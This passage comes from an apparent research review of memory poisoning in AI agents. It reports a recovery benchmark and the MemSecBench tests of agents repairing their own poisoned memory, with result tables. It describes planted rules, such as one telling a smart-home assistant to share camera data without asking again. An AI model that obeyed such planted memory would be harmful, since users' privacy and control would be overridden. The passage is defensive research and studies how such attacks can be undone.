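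*memorywire* does not give the three components of the 0.64 score. If the five classes are the same size, removing four gives an eradication of 0.80, and the harmonic mean can be as high as 0.89. The procedure must therefore also have lost useful memories or let some planted content return. Deleting by source would also remove true facts from untrusted sources, which may account for part of the loss.

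No automatic procedure removed the entangled entries without destroying useful memory. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets them aside for a person to review. Deleting by source works only if each rewrite keeps the source label, and Mem0's extraction often drops it. Munirathinam created the benchmark, the memory format and the winning procedure, and acknowledges that this makes the result a self-evaluation.

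### Agents that repair their own memory

An agent could also inspect its own memory, judge each entry by its meaning and edit out only the harmful part. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench*, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three models. In one case, somebody plants a rule telling a smart-home assistant to share device and camera information with an after-sales team without asking again.

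On average, the planted content entered memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then gave the agent the same general repair request in every case, without saying what was wrong. A judge model compared the memory before and after the request.

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Planted content gone, all required harmless memories kept | 56.1% |
| Planted content gone, harmless memory lost | 30.2% |
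| Planted content still there, harmless memories kept | 6.4% |
| Planted content still there, harmless memory lost | 7.3% |

Agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of cases. Far more repairs failed because the agent damaged something else than because it left the planted content active. Losing even one required memory counts as a failure, and the averages do not show whether agents typically lost one entry or many.

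The next table gives the share of fully successful repairs for each configuration. "Built-in" means the agent program's own file-based memory.

| Memory system | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | Hermes, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 46% | 70% | 88% | 37% | 47% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 35% | 65% | 86% | 32% | 60% | 62% |
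| Mem0 with a graph | 39% | 56% | 87% | 32% | 55% | 35% |
| A-MEM | 88% | 89% | 93% | 21% | 49% | 24% |

OpenClaw did better than Hermes in all 12 comparisons where both used the same model and memory system, though sometimes only slightly. A-MEM had both the best result (93%) and the worst (21%), depending on the agent program. How an agent program lets the model read and edit its memory therefore seems to matter at least as much as how the memory stores text. Small differences in the table mean little, because each configuration attempted each case only once and the judge agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of labels.

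The repair was also tested at an easy stage, before the agents doing it had acted on the planted content or stored records of doing so. This was because Chen and colleagues made separate copies of the poisoned memory for the repair and for the later task that could cause harm. The researchers did not run that task on the repaired memories, so the 56.1% describes what was left in the store, not how the agents would behave afterwards.
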